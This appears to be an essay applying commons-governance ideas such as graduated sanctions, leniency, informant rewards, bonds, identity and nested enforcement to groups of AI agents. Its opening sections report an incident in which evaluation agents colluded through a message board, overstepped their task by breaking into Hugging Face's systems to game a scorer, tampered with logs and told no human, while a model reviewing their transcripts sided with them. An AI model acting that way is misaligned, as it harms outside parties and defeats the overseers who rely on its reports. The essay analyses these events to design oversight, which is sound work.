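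Approval from other agents could also override an agent's own doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that stopped before running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because those systems were outside its task. Another agent then posted GO with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second had no more right than the first to permit the act.

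The same procedure occasionally restrained the agents. One that wanted to email the owner of a private dataset asked the board for consent or a veto. Another replied that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first agent dropped the idea. According to METR, the agent that objected was itself working from hacked systems and probably took part in the attack, so it applied an ethical limit to one tactic but not to the whole project.

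Many agents also took risks for the group. Recruiters looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to try experiments that could ruin their own chances in the test. METR noticed no free riding, and Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that the pressure to make these sacrifices seemed very human. In the contribution games, by contrast, many agents would not spend even one token to punish a free rider. But some of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they risked little by volunteering.

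### Few doubts and no warnings

Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% soon joined in. METR found that agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, so ignorance does not explain why they took part. One agent justified continuing with the words "task impossible, peers doing it".

It is harder to say how many seriously questioned what they were doing. According to the explanatory website *The Hugging Face Incident*, at least 20 of 1,206 agents (under 2%) asked themselves whether they should take part in the attack or in other cheating. The website's count doesn't show how many questioned the attack itself. A few agents went further. OpenAI quotes two that refused to join because the others were clearly hacking, and reports that some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

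None of these agents told a human what the others were doing. METR searched all the transcripts for agents that considered raising the alarm about other agents' conduct and found between three and six, none of which tried. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no way to reach anyone and did not look for one. Some reported problems to the message board instead, as if it were the proper authority. One that saw a private key in some logs posted a message asking the other agents to contain the leak.

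These agents had no duty to report and no reward for reporting, so their silence is weak evidence about what agents would do if they had either. Castellón's farmers did accuse one another, but they stood to receive part of the fine.

The agents also had unusual reasons to work together. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* notes that no model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents given these tasks shared an interest in beating the scorer. OpenAI had also trained its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to unofficial channels. The agents also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses for its customers. In later tests, the normal instructions and software cut the models' tendency to break into other systems by a factor of more than 100. The incident therefore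 shows that agents can organise themselves effectively around an offence, but gives little evidence of how often they would do so in ordinary use.

Shared blind spots also affected the investigation. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description. The first reviewing agent did not clearly say that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because the agent had obtained the board's approval.

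METR found no sign that the reviewers lied, but could not rule it out. The reviewers may also have missed agents that thought about warning someone. A warning that reached people would have been harder to miss. OpenAI says it discovered the extent of the activity after a security alert on 19 July.

### Leniency for the first to confess

Cartel investigators face a similar problem. The firms in a price-fixing agreement know what they have done, but all profit from keeping quiet. Competition authorities therefore offer immunity to the first firm that confesses and brings evidence. Idowu and colleagues cite the European truck cartel, which the European Commission fined €2.93 billion in 2016. MAN revealed the cartel and avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion, while firms that cooperated later received smaller reductions.

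Idowu and colleagues propose the same for AI agents. The first to leave a joint offence and hand over its records would escape punishment. Suppose each agent gains 4 from the offence and faces a penalty of 20 if anyone exposes it. An agent that confesses first gives up its gain and avoids the penalty, so it ends up with 0. Staying silent yields, on average, 4 minus 20 times the chance of exposure, so confessing is better once that chance is above one in five. This is the same deterrence condition as before, except that a fellow offender, as well as an audit, can now expose the offence.

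| Chance that an audit exposes the group | Chance of another agent confessing above which it pays to confess |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 5 |
| 10% | 1 in 9 |
| 15% | 1 in 17 |
| More than 20% | Confessing pays even if no other agent would |

Leniency thus depends on agents fearing an audit or distrusting one another. Copies of one model may have little reason for distrust, because a copy inclined to keep quiet can expect the others to do the same. But a developer that trained the model to confess would change every copy at once.

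The penalty must also be heavy enough for immunity to be worth having, but under graduated sanctions a first offence may bring only a warning, and an agent gains almost nothing by escaping that. An operator could keep light first penalties for agents that break a rule alone and impose heavier ones when several break it together. This would still fit Ostrom's principle, under which penalties also rise with the seriousness of the offence.

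An agent can confess only if it knows it has something to confess. The agents of July 2026 often knew, but Idowu and colleagues point out that agents can learn to collude through trial and error without representing it as collusion. An offer of immunity would give agents that learned this way no reason to confess. It would also give little reason to an agent that could escape its penalty by restarting under a new name.

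### Rewards for informants

An operator could also reward agents for reporting offences they took no part in. Idowu and colleagues suggest rewarding ordinary agents for reports that an overseer confirms, or adding "shadow agents" that watch the others and earn rewards only for detecting collusion. Unlike the monitors in Ostrom's villages, a shadow agent has no share in the resource. That helps when the group is stealing from outsiders, because a monitor that shared in the proceeds would have a reason to join in.

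Rewards for reporting tempt agents to accuse the innocent. Suppose an informant earns 10 for every report the overseer upholds, and the overseer wrongly upholds one false report in 20. A false report then earns 0.5 on average, and an agent can file thousands of them. If each rejected report loses the informant 1, a false report loses 0.45 on average, while an honest one is still worth filing if its chance of being upheld is better than one in 11. The penalty only works if the overseer can check reports accurately, and Idowu and colleagues expect that to be difficult when an agent's evidence is a summary or a probability rather than a document.

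Two agents could also stage an offence, with one committing it, the other reporting it and both sharing the reward. To prevent this, the reward has to be smaller than the offender's penalty. Castellón's rule met this condition because the accuser received only part of what the offender paid. A reward for reporting offences that bring only a warning would make staging them profitable.

Informants also need protection, since other agents may refuse to deal with one that has reported them. Idowu and colleagues describe a solution that Banerjee proposed in 2023 for programs that set prices. The operator promises to make up the lost income of the first program that breaks a price-fixing arrangement, but only if the others cut prices to punish it. If the promise is credible, each program tries to break the arrangement first, and the operator never has to pay. An operator whose agents share a cluster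 could guarantee an informant's processor time in the same way.

A report also has to reach someone who will act on it. OpenAI's staff noticed some of the message-board activity in late May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious traffic to agents using an improvised board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation. If an agent had sent a warning that week, it might have received the same answer.

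### Independent audits

Audits do not depend on agents reporting one another. Idowu and colleagues recommend auditing at random as well as after suspicious activity, so that agents cannot predict when they will be checked and behave well only then. Auditors could replay an episode with the agents' communication cut off to see whether the coordination persists. Idowu and colleagues also want to keep the people who run the agents from controlling the thresholds for detection and punishment.

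An audit depends on records that the agents cannot change. METR found altered entries in about 7% of its transcripts. All were small, obvious tests by agents hoping to fool the scorer. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, and METR could not rule out more skilful changes that it had missed.

OpenAI already had programs that read its models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but they did not cover these evaluations. The company says its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. These programs took no part in the test and would not have benefited from the agents' success. But if they use the same model as the agents, they may be too generous, as METR's reviewers were.

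Finally, auditors need to be able to choose which records they see. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which covered only around 30% of the relevant activity. METR asked for a broader set, chosen by a simple search, and eventually received transcripts that covered more than 90%. OpenAI gave METR free use of its models but did not otherwise pay for the investigation. It did set the dates, and it could remove confidential details. The agreed scope did not include whether the agents had used the board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. Auditors who answered to the companies at risk, as Valencia's guards answered to the farmers, would probably have insisted on investigating that.

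## Membership and identity: excluding outsiders and tracing offences

An audit can show that some agent took more than its share. To apply graduated penalties, the enforcers also have to know whether the same agent has offended before, so they need a lasting record under a name the agent cannot discard. Expulsion, the most severe penalty, also requires a closed list of members, because it works only if the group can keep the expelled member out and has no effect on outsiders.

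The villages Ostrom studied could exclude outsiders and trace offences with almost no effort. A farmer could not abandon his field and return under a new identity, and his neighbours recognised strangers on sight. A group of divers in northern Mexico knew one another just as well but had no power to keep strangers away.

### The divers of Puerto Peñasco

In 2002, a cooperative of 22 commercial divers in Puerto Peñasco, on the Gulf of California, closed about 30% of its fishing grounds so that rock scallops and black murex snails could recover. The reserves covered the offshore island of San Jorge and two areas near the port. *Lack of Cross-Scale Linkages Reduces Robustness of Community-Based Fisheries Management* (Cudney-Bueno and Basurto, 2009) follows the reserves from their creation to their collapse.

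The divers had a scale of penalties that ran from a warning on the water to expulsion, but they relied mostly on shame. Often someone mentioned a breach at a meeting without naming the culprit, who assumed that others knew. Leaving out the name also protected the informer. When interviewers asked whether it was worse to be known as a cheat or as an accuser, almost none of the divers could choose.

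It worked well at first. Cudney-Bueno and Basurto confirmed only 13 cases of poaching in at least 2,000 fishing trips. Within two years, the density of young scallops had risen by up to 41% in the coastal reserves, and young murex had more than tripled in the areas still open to fishing.

News of the recovery spread, and in 2004 boats arrived from more than 300 kilometres away to fish the island. The government had never formally recognised the reserves, so the divers had no right to turn anyone away. The navy and the local fisheries office had helped with patrols before, but only as a favour, and the head of that office had since been replaced. The divers confronted the outsiders at least three times. They considered using force but decided the legal risk was too great.

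The divers who had traditionally fished the island then returned to get a share before the outsiders took everything. In one month, the island's stocks fell by half. Divers who worked near the shore then fished the coastal reserves, although no outsider had touched them. They saw no reason to hold back while their colleagues brought in large catches that would probably push prices down. Less than two months after the first outside boats appeared, every member of the cooperative had broken the rules.

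By then, close ties made enforcement harder. Almost everyone had something to hide, and nobody wanted to accuse a friend. Some leading members stayed away from meetings to avoid particular people, including relatives. Only one of the next six meetings had enough members to make decisions.

The cooperative's penalties had worked on people who cared what the other divers thought of them, but not on crews who lived eight hours away by boat and would never attend a meeting. The outsiders did damage beyond their own catch because they destroyed each diver's confidence that restraint was worthwhile. A similar collapse could happen among AI agents that share a request quota if unregistered agents start using it too.

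This is a single case, and the outsiders arrived around the time the divers lost their ally in local government, so Cudney-Bueno and Basurto could not say how much each cause contributed. Later events suggest that the missing boundary mattered. In 2006, the government gave the cooperative exclusive rights to the rock scallops in its fishing grounds. Once they had this boundary, which they needed a higher authority to set, the divers resumed their monitoring and meetings.

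### Every offence a first offence

A boundary does not help much if an expelled member can rejoin under another name. Friedman and Resnick's *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and after that group banished her, she joined another.

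The penalty ladder described earlier fails if offenders can easily take new names. In that example, each offence brought a gain of 4, monitors caught half of all offences, and the first catch led only to a warning. An offender who takes a new name after every warning commits an average of two offences per name, for an average gain of 8, and never pays a fine.

Friedman and Resnick studied the problem with a game in which random pairs of players meet each round and choose to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players.

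If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate, because players can punish a cheat in the next round by cheating him back. If players can change names freely, a cheat can take his 2 and return as a newcomer whom everybody trusts. Players can prevent this by requiring newcomers to cooperate until they are established, even though established players often cheat them. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues". Nobody then wants to start again under a new name, but honest newcomers get the same bad treatment.

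It would be kinder to trust newcomers until someone misbehaves and only then punish everybody for a while. But in a large group, somebody makes a mistake in almost every round, so the punishment would hardly ever stop. Friedman and Resnick prove that when players occasionally make mistakes and the group is large, no stable arrangement does noticeably better than paying dues. The average payoff per round is then about

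1 − α/(2 − α)

compared with 1 if everyone cooperated. If players stay for 20 rounds on average, α is 0.05 and the group loses under 3%. If they stay for only four, α is 0.25 and it loses about 14%. Distrust of newcomers would therefore cost a village very little, but it could be a serious burden on a population of agents that each exist for one short task.

Dues for newcomers take many forms. New sellers on the auction site eBay may have to accept lower prices. When people trade playing cards online, the trader without a reputation sends a card first and hopes the other will send one back. An operator could similarly give a new agent a small processor allowance and raise it as the agent builds a clean record.

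### What a new name has to cost

A group can also charge for a name directly, through a non-refundable entry fee or a bond. A bond is a deposit that members get back when they leave, unless they have broken the rules, so an honest member loses only the use of the money in the meantime. Friedman and Resnick note that somebody has to decide when a member forfeits a bond, a decision that a fee doesn't require.

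Suppose that a member forfeits the whole bond *B* and loses the name the first time monitors catch an offence. With gain *g* and chance of detection *p*, the deterrence condition becomes

*pB* ≥ *g*, or *B* ≥ *g*/*p*

With a gain of 4 and a detection rate of one half, the bond must be at least 8. An offender takes 8 on average before monitors catch him, so the bond cancels out his expected takings.

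Taking the whole bond for a first offence would abandon the leniency that graduated sanctions are meant to provide. A group could keep the ladder and take the bond only from members who drop a name that has offences on it. The bond then has to be worth at least as much as a clean record. In the earlier example, the short-sighted offender made a net gain of 11 before the rising fines stopped him, so a clean record is worth 11 to him. He will keep buying new ones if they cost less. The table repeats both calculations for the same ladder at other detection rates.

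| Chance of detection | Smallest bond if the first catch forfeits all of it | Smallest bond if the ladder applies and dropping a bad record forfeits the bond |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 4 | 4 |
| 1 in 2 | 8 | 11 |
| 1 in 4 | 16 | 27 |
| 1 in 10 | 40 | 95 |

Forgiving early offences makes a clean record more valuable, so a lenient group needs a larger bond. Better monitoring reduces the required bond in both columns.

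A single entry fee rarely suits both rich and poor participants. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones, and players stay for ten rounds on average. Cheating earns 1 more than cooperating, so a fee has to be about 100 to deter the rich. But a poor player can expect to earn only about 10 from a lifetime of cooperation, so a fee that high would keep the poor out. Among AI agents, a bond that a large company would hardly notice could exclude a student's project.

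Friedman and Resnick's preferred solution is a name that each person can get only once in each community. The player writes a chosen name on a sheet of paper and seals it in an envelope with carbon paper. An issuer checks who the player is, confirms that this person has not asked before, and signs the outside, which copies the signature onto the sheet inside. The issuer never sees the name, but the signature shows everyone else that it is genuine. Encryption can do the same electronically. Players would remain free to use ordinary names, but others would distrust those who did.

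### Copies, restarts and operators

The once-only name works only if the issuer can tell whether two requests come from the same person, which is much harder with software. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical household assistant that makes 17 copies of itself to improve an internet connection. The copies consult other companies' models and bring in a group of small, cheap agents. Three months later, the FBI calls because one of the AIs involved used a defence contractor's network without permission. The small agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the agent that approved the connection. It is also unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or 18.

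The penalty depends on whether an enforcer counts copies of an agent separately or together. If 100 copies each take too much once, an enforcer that keeps a record for each copy will find 100 first offences and issue 100 warnings, while one that keeps a single record for all of them will find one offender with 100 offences.

Restarting an agent causes a different problem, because the agent may then know nothing about a long record of offences under its name. An operator can delete its memory, and many agents keep none between tasks anyway. The operator can keep the agent informed by stating the record in every prompt, as in the market experiment.

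An alternative is to record offences against the operator, the person or company that runs the agents. Arbel and colleagues use the term "thin" identity for the link between an AI's actions and a responsible human. An operator remembers past penalties, usually has money to lose and can change how its agents behave.

The ladder of penalties would need adjusting because operators differ greatly in size. Suppose that honest agents break a rule by accident in one task out of 100. An operator with 10,000 agents would commit about 100 breaches each time they all did one task. If penalties depended only on the number of breaches, this operator would be suspended almost immediately, while a reckless operator with three agents might never get past a warning. Penalties would have to depend on the rate of breaches as well as the number, which still matters because large operators can do more damage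 in total.

Arbel and colleagues argue that making operators liable often won't be enough. An operator may be abroad, bankrupt or impossible to find, and even a careful one cannot check every decision its agents make. They compare relying on operator liability alone to a legal system that held Walmart responsible for an employee's killing spree but could not punish the employee. They therefore also want "thick" identity, which means sorting AIs into lasting units with consistent goals that penalties can influence.

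The proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that AIs run and humans own. It can own property and be sued, and it can act only by presenting a digital certificate. The AIs in charge would need its money and computing power to pursue their goals, so they would share control only with AIs that had the same goals. Companies whose AIs chose badly would run out of resources. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the units to form by themselves, without anyone having to count agents.

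The certificate would tie each action to a human owner, which is useful whatever the AIs want. The rest of the argument is more speculative because it depends on AIs having long-term goals that losing money would frustrate. An agent that cares only about finishing its current task might be willing to bankrupt its company to do it.

### Deterrence and containment

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, designs a set of rules for agents that maintain a shared store of knowledge, and takes memoryless agents into account. Penalties rise from warnings through limits on how often an agent may contribute to the loss of privileges and finally a ban. Johnson separates two things that these penalties can do:

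- Deterrence changes what an agent or its operator chooses to do. It works only if one of them knows about the penalty and cares about it.
- Containment limits what the agent is able to do. It works even if nobody on the other side is paying attention.

Suppose a faulty agent with no memory submits 1,000 worthless entries a day. A warning will change nothing unless the agent's operator reads it. A limit of ten entries a day will immediately block 99% of the worthless entries, even if the agent doesn't understand the limit.

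Some agents misbehave only because they are broken. Johnson's protocol would try to distinguish them from hostile agents by their errors, since random mistakes suggest a fault and a consistent bias suggests intent. A broken agent would go into quarantine, where its votes would count for less and its entries would wait longer for review, but its offences would not go on its record. If nobody repaired it in time, it would move to the ordinary ladder of sanctions. This keeps the villages' leniency towards accidents while still restraining the faulty agent.

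Containment can restrict an agent that doesn't care about penalties, but only if the agent keeps the same name. A limit of ten entries a day per name achieves little against an operator who can create 100 names. Johnson's protocol gives newcomers very little voting weight, but Johnson acknowledges that someone could create thousands of new names at almost no cost. If a newcomer's vote counted for a twentieth of a trusted agent's, 2,000 new names could outvote 99 trusted agents. Johnson therefore suggests charging operators to register and limiting how quickly they can create names.

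Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 simple programmed agents, some honest and others lazy, broken or hostile. In the version with fewer hostile agents, 82.6% of the entries the protocol accepted were good, compared with 79.1% under a simple majority vote. The advantage came from giving more weight to agents with good records, since the figure fell to 79.4% without that weighting. Hiding votes until everyone had voted mattered even more, and the figure fell to 74.4% without it.

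The simulation provides no evidence about graduated sanctions. Johnson reports that no agent broke enough rules to trigger one, and that removing the sanctions did not change the results. But the paper also lists a 3.3% rate of wrongful sanctions, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that no agent triggered one. The population was also closed, so no agent could return under a new name.

### Ethereum's deposits

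Ethereum, the network behind the cryptocurrency ether (ETH), has used bonds for years among participants who may be anonymous. Computers called validators propose and approve new blocks of transactions. The usual minimum deposit for a validator is 32 ETH. Anyone who can pay it may join, without disclosing who they are or which validators they own.

Ethereum validators lose part of their deposit, a penalty called slashing, if they contradict themselves. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a guide to Ethereum's design, slashing covers proposing two different blocks for the same position in the chain and casting conflicting votes. Validators sign their messages, so two contradictory ones prove the offence to anybody who sees them, without the need for a witness or judge.

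A slashed validator immediately loses a small part of its deposit and has to leave the network. According to Rated's *Slashing Penalties*, an upgrade called Electra cut this first penalty from 1/32 of the deposit to 1/4096. For a deposit of 32 ETH, it fell from 1 ETH to about 0.008 ETH. The validator also pays penalties for failing to do its work during the 36 days before it can withdraw. eth2book estimates these penalties at roughly 0.08 ETH when there are 500,000 validators.

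Halfway through those 36 days comes the correlation penalty, which depends on how many others offended at about the same time. Let *D* be the validator's deposit, *X* the total deposits of all validators slashed from 18 days before its own slashing to 18 days after, and *T* the deposits of all active validators. The penalty is

min(*D*, 3*XD*/*T*)

The validator therefore loses a fraction of its deposit equal to three times the offenders' share of all deposits, up to the whole deposit. Before Electra, the network rounded the penalty down to a whole number of ETH, so isolated offenders paid nothing. Ethereum's published code for Electra calculates the penalty more finely. Active validators held 43.8 million ETH at the end of September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). With that total, the formula gives the following results.

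| Deposits slashed in the period | Correlation penalty on a validator with 32 ETH |
|---|---|
| 32 ETH, a single validator | 0.00007 ETH |
| 438,000 ETH, or 1% of the total | 0.96 ETH |
| 4.38 million ETH, or 10% | 9.6 ETH |
| 14.6 million ETH or more, at least a third | 32 ETH |

Ostrom's villages raised penalties for repeat offenders, but Ethereum raises them when many validators offend together, so it needs no record of past offences. Attackers also can't reduce this penalty by splitting their stake. Someone who commits an offence with 438,000 ETH loses about 13,140 ETH to it, whether the stake is spread over a few hundred validators or many thousands. That makes the formula attractive for AI agents, whose operators can easily create new identities.

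The penalty for isolated offences is also low for a good reason. As far as eth2book could determine, almost every slashing so far was an accident in which an operator ran the same validator on two computers at once, perhaps to keep it online if one failed, and the two copies contradicted each other. However, many accidents at once look the same as an attack. If a fault in popular software made 10% of validators contradict themselves, their honest owners would lose almost a third of their deposits. Thousands of copies of one AI model could just as easily make the same mistake together.

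According to eth2book, no validator paid a correlation penalty above zero in Ethereum's early years, so it is hard to say how well the heavy penalties deter attacks. The threat may have worked, or nobody may have been seriously considering an attack.

Slashing can punish only offences that leave contradictory signatures. It cannot detect a validator that omits certain people's transactions or sends its earnings to the wrong address. *MetaMask Starts Ethereum Validator Exits After Staking Incident* (Jones, 2026) reported that the wallet company MetaMask began withdrawing thousands of validators in October 2026 because their rewards had gone to an unexpected address. Paying a different address produces no contradictory signatures, and the network cannot determine who ought to receive the money. Slashing would also miss most resource grabbing by AI agents, because an agent can take too much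 processor time without signing conflicting statements.

### Crawlers in disguise

Websites face AI programs that post no deposit. Crawlers download pages in bulk, often to train AI models or help them answer questions, and use up server capacity that human readers also need. In April 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that the bandwidth used to download images, videos and other media from its sites had grown by 50% since January 2024. Bots accounted for about 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Human readers tend to request popular pages, which nearby servers store, whereas crawlers also request obscure pages that must come from the main data centres.

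Website operators usually start by asking crawlers, through a file called robots.txt, to leave certain pages alone, but obeying is voluntary. If a crawler ignores the request, the operator can slow it down, make it pass a test or block it. These steps resemble graduated sanctions, but they work mostly by limiting the crawler, whether or not its owner cares.

They also depend on recognising the crawler. By convention, a crawler sends its name with each request, but it can just as easily send the name of an ordinary web browser. In August 2025, the internet company Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of doing this and switching network addresses when websites blocked its declared crawler. Perplexity disputed the accusation. Later that year, the Wikimedia Foundation found that much of an apparent surge in human readers in May and June had come from bots built to avoid detection.

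Some websites now use Anubis, a program that makes each new visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before it shows the page. A person's browser solves one puzzle, and the person can then read for as long as they like. A crawler that keeps changing its identity has to solve a new puzzle every time, while one that keeps the same identity is easier to slow down. Each puzzle takes little computing power, though, so a well-funded company may pay for it.

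Another approach lets honest crawlers prove who they are. Under Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard that Cloudflare and others began promoting in 2025, a crawler signs its requests with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public one. This prevents others from impersonating a trusted crawler. But a signature cannot expose a crawler that poses as a person, because human visitors do not sign their requests. Websites could treat every unsigned visitor with suspicion, as Friedman and Resnick's players treat people with ordinary names, but that would burden human readers.

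### Bonds for AI agents

The legal scholar Eric Alston proposes extending bonds to AI agents more generally (Legal Theory Blog, *Alston on Bonded Penalties for AI Agents*, September 2026). His proposal is for cases where nobody could be made to pay through a lawsuit. The operator may be anonymous or penniless, or the harm may come from many agents interacting, none of which did anything wrong by itself.

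Under Alston's proposal, an agent would have to post a bond to get the credential that lets it operate. The marketplace or other venue where it works would hold the money, and the agent would automatically forfeit it if defined events occurred. The venue could also exclude the agent by cancelling the same credential. The bond would cover harm to outsiders, which Ostrom's cases left out. Alston says each of these features already exists somewhere, including on blockchains like Ethereum, and that his contribution is to combine them.

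Alston argues that a bond influences an agent more directly than a lawsuit does, because the loss is immediate, known in advance and taken from resources the agent controls. That seems right for offences that a program can recognise. When the harm comes from many harmless-looking actions, someone still has to decide whose bond to take. A rule like Ethereum's could charge agents more when many of them trigger it together, but only if a program could detect the triggering event.

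Alston avoids recommending a size for the bond because agents will adapt to whatever rule a venue adopts. Choosing a size is also difficult because, by the calculation above, it depends on the chance of detection, and a venue cannot count the offences it misses. The venue could estimate that chance by staging some offences and seeing how many its monitors catch, though real offenders may be better at hiding.

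In *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, Pearson considers when the threat of losing money would improve an agent's behaviour if no responsible human can be found. The agent would need a lasting identity, a reason to value money and assets that the law can reach. Pearson thinks most agents would value money because they need computing power to do anything. But the law may take money from an account that is separate from whatever makes the agent's decisions. An agent is essentially a program that repeatedly calls a language model. Its operator can change the model, the program or the memory, and the same account may remain after all three have been replaced.

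An offender's wealth also limits the effect of a fine, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem. An offender who owns 10 loses no more from a fine of 1,000 than from a fine of 10. A bond partly solves this by collecting the money in advance. But as Pearson points out, if an agent with no owner needs money to register, it must already have earned or borrowed that money while unregistered.

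Pearson suggests requiring credentials at the companies that sell computing power, which every agent needs. This would catch agents that rent processors openly, but not those that run on private hardware or use stolen credentials. *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel's reply to the essay, concludes that the approach works for agents that depend enough on lawful services, which he thinks may describe most agents most of the time. The agents of July 2026 would have been a hard case, because they had processors from OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get what they wanted. A bond posted by OpenAI could have paid for the damage, but it would have deterred the agents only if they had known about it and cared whether their operator lost money.

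## Scale: group size and nested enforcement

A bond or a lasting identity ties an offence to an offender, but only after somebody notices the offence. In Valencia, a farmer could watch the neighbour ahead of him in the rotation, but in a population of thousands, most users never meet and few would know whom to watch.

### What grows with numbers

A group of *n* users contains

*n*(*n* − 1)/2

pairs who could watch each other. Ten users make 45 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million. Nobody has to watch every pair, and on a canal each farmer needs to watch only one or two others. The count matters more for reputation. A villager can remember how nine neighbours have behaved, but a user among 10,000 would have to remember 9,999 or trust somebody else's records.

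The numbers of hired guards and random checks grow more slowly. If an offender gains 4 from an offence and the penalty is 20, as in the inspection game, the deterrence condition requires monitors to check each user at least one time in five. The table also assumes that one guard can monitor 100 users.

| Users | Pairs | Checks per round | Guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 2 | 1 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 20 | 1 |
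| 1,000 | 499,500 | 200 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 2,000 | 100 |

Checks rise in step with the number of users, so each user's share of the cost stays the same, provided that everyone pays.

A much smaller sample is enough to estimate how common cheating is. Random checks on 400 users will give the share of cheaters to within about 5 percentage points, whether the group has 10,000 members or 10 million. But with 400 checks among 10,000 users, each user has a 4% chance of being checked, which is far too low to deter anyone in this example.

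### Why middling groups did best

Arun Agrawal and the economist Sanjeev Goyal studied 28 forest councils in Kumaon, in the Indian Himalaya, for *Group Size and Collective Action* (2001). The villagers relied on guards, and middle-sized groups were more likely than small or large ones to provide them. Part of the explanation is that a village cannot hire a fraction of a guard. If a guard costs 1,000 a year, ten households must each pay 100, while a hundred households need to pay only 10 each. In principle, a large village can easily afford the guard, but it has more trouble collecting the money and keeping non-payers out of the forest.

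*Nonlinear effects of group size on collective action and resource outcomes* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2013) supports the same pattern with better controls. It uses data from Wolong Nature Reserve in China, where from 2001 the administration assigned about 40,100 hectares of forest to around 1,100 households, in groups of one to 16, and paid them to guard it against illegal logging. The households could not choose their group or their forest, so the results are unlikely to reflect friends forming groups of a convenient size.

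Each group decided how often to patrol and whether to take turns. If inspectors found illegal logging, every household in the group lost part of its payment, unless the group had reported the culprit. Households in groups of eight or nine patrolled the most, about 9.2 working days a year each. Forest cover also grew most in areas guarded by nine households, by 15.8% between 2001 and 2007.

Yang and colleagues trace the peak to two opposing effects. With other factors held at their averages, each additional household raised the probability that a household did no patrolling by 15%. But it also made groups 10% more likely to punish members who shirked, and groups that did so had 52% less free riding. Larger groups also had more labour to draw on, and their members worried more about falling out with so many people. These advantages outweighed the increase in free riding up to about nine households,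 but not beyond that.

There is no reason to expect nine to be the best number elsewhere. Wolong is a showpiece with plenty of money for payments and inspections, and according to the study, the peak is likely to move with circumstances. It could be very different for software agents, since a program that watches ten agents can often watch a thousand with few extra resources. The reason for a peak probably does carry over. A group has to be large enough to support enforcement and small enough that its members still do their part.

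Communities can respond to growth by splitting. Atlas of Science's *A tipping point in the size of human groups for successful cooperation* summarises research on hundreds of communities in the Italian Alps that owned forest and pasture in common. Between the 13th and 19th centuries, the region's population more than doubled, but the average community stayed the same size because those that grew too large divided into two or more independent ones. Splitting works for a pasture, which people can divide with a wall, but less well for a river, because the new communities would still share the same water.

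### Small bodies inside larger ones

Nested enforcement lets groups stay small while they share a large resource. Ostrom describes nine irrigation societies in the Philippines that each ran their own canals but formed a federation to maintain the dam they all used. In *The Struggle to Govern the Commons*, Dietz, Ostrom and Stern later recommended redundant layers of institutions for larger problems such as deforestation and cross-border pollution, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

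Nesting greatly reduces the number of pairs. Suppose 10,000 users form groups of ten, each group sends one member to a council of ten, each council sends one to a higher council, and so on up to a single body at the top. The resulting 1,111 bodies have 45 pairs each, for a total of 49,995. The undivided population has 49,995,000 pairs, a thousand times as many.

However, the saving depends on who deals with whom. A farmer quarrels mostly with his neighbors on the canal, who are already in his group. If the 10,000 users dealt with one another at random, only one dispute in 1,100 would be between members of the same group of ten, and nine in ten would go to the top level. Agents that queue for the same processor are like farmers on a canal, and an operator could put them in the same group. Agents that buy and sell on the open internet are closer to the random case, so small groups would settle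 few of their disputes.

### A stolen turn on the Quart canal

Valencia's water court has judged disputes between irrigators for centuries. Its members are the syndics of the eight canals, all working farmers. Tribunal de las Aguas' *Operation* and Fairén Guillén's *The Oral and Efficient Process before the Thousand-Year-Old the Valencian Water Tribunal* describe its procedure in enough detail to follow a case through the layers. Suppose a farmer on the Quart canal, which leaves the river on its right bank, takes water on a day that belongs to his neighbour.

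1. The canal's guard sees the open gate, or the neighbour complains.
2. Quart's own syndic investigates. He can inspect the field and question witnesses. He can also close the case if the two farmers settle and the rest of the canal has not suffered, or if the offender pays for the damage on the spot.
3. Otherwise the guard summons the farmer to the door of the cathedral at noon on the following Thursday.
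4. The guard or the neighbour presents the case aloud, and the farmer answers for himself. There are no lawyers and no written pleadings. If the facts are unclear, the whole court can go and look at the field.
5. The syndics of the other canals decide. Quart's syndic takes no part, and because Quart is on the right bank, the syndics from the left bank propose the sentence.
6. Quart's syndic carries out the sentence. The penalty comes from Quart's own rules, so the court does not impose one scale on everybody.

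The court's rulings cannot be appealed. Fairén Guillén explains this with a local maxim, "the Sun does not stand still", meaning that the crop would be dead by the time a higher court ruled. He was an honorary judge of the court and plainly loves it, and he is not much worried about the harm this rule could do. He also reports that the court largely assumes guards tell the truth. A farmer wrongly accused by a guard would therefore have little chance of winning at the hearing and no way to challenge the ruling afterwards.

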